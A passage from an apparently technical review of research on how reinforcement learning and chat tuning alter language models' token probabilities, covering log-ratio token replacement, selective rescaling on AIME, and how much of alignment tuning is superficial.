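Replacing a small share of tokens was therefore enough to add or remove the whole benefit of training. Akgül and colleagues report that a similar replacement reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was guaranteed because both models always chose their most likely token, so using the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed produced its own answer word for word. In their more informative control, random replacements from the original model's 20 most likely tokens gave no improvement.

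Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, used the log-ratio to choose which tokens to replace. They generated text with the original model and, whenever a token's log-ratio was strongly negative, redrew that token from the trained model. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way was enough to match the trained model. Choosing tokens by the size of the difference between the two distributions, or by the original model's uncertainty, required more replacements. The sign of the log-ratio therefore provides useful information beyond its size.

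Huang and colleagues then applied rescaling selectively to DAPO-32B. When the trained model drew a token with a log-ratio below a threshold, they redrew from the rescaled distribution with $\lambda = 1.1$. Redrawing at 5.2% of positions raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.5% to 55.3%, about 27 more correct answers out of 960. Redrawing at 20% of positions gave 55.1%, so most of the benefit came from a few positions. Part of the gain may come from redrawing itself, which makes tokens with a negative log-ratio less likely even at $\lambda = 1$.

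One proposed reason so few tokens change is that this kind of training updates a token's logits in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. Other things being equal, a token with a probability of 0.2 gets an update 80 times as large as one with a probability of 0.99. Most tokens in a solution are nearly certain given what came before, so training hardly affects them.

A transplant therefore needs the small pair's log-ratio to be right mainly at the few positions that decide the result. Akgül and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes tokens mostly where the original model is uncertain, and a larger model may be uncertain in different places. Ouyang and colleagues found that transplants work better between pairs with similar logit differences, but they averaged the similarity over all tokens, including the many that training barely affects, so their finding doesn't show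 whether the pairs agree at the deciding positions.

### Style, reasoning and knowledge

Several of these results fit the view that tuning mostly changes style and approach, while knowledge comes from pretraining. Meng and colleagues found that even where the two models differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the original model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and 80% for DAPO. Reinforcement learning mostly reranked options that were already likely under the original model.

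But small changes in favor of likely tokens can add up to a large change in the whole response. Suppose a particular solution depends on 38 choices, and training raises the probability of each from 0.3 to 0.8. The log-ratio of the whole solution is about 37. The original model would write this solution about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, and the trained model about once in 5,000. The original model can still solve the problem more often than once in $10^{20}$ attempts, because many different solutions reach the right answer.

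It is also hard to tell from a word alone whether a change is stylistic. Meng and colleagues found that "the" was among the most frequent words at positions where the models differed greatly, although the models agreed at most of its occurrences. When they put the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions, the replacements usually looked as reasonable to a reader, but accuracy still collapsed. Some of the words on Liu and colleagues' list could also have affected whether an answer was correct.

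In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of chat tuning is superficial. They trained only a base model's final output layer to reproduce the chat model's next-token probabilities. The table shows their results for Llama 2.

| Benchmark | Size | Base | New output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
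| GSM8K | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On average, the new layer recovered 58% of the improvement in math and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA. It also eliminated toxic and harmful responses in tests, as full tuning did. The base and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens of a response. The new layer removed almost all of the difference there, but later differences were harder to remove.

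In one of their examples, the modified model was asked for the total price of some pastries. It set out the calculation step by step, as the chat model did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of the correct 694, which the chat model wrote. Tuning had changed the preferred first digit on the right side of the equation from 8 to 6, which decided the answer, and the new layer missed this change.

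*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a related experiment with newer models. Llama 3 70B, a base model, wrote most of each response, and Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a single word whenever the base model was uncertain. These few words were enough to make the base model's output as narrow and predictable as a tuned model's. This is evidence that style is important for predictability, but predictable text isn't necessarily correct.

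By contrast, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than chat tuning. It cites earlier work that found that base and chat models differ almost entirely in discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers.

None of these measurements can establish where a model's knowledge came from. Tuning may make a correct name more likely by teaching the model a fact or by making it answer with a fact it already had, and the log-ratio would be positive in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the base model can give the same fact when the prompt makes clear that it should answer.
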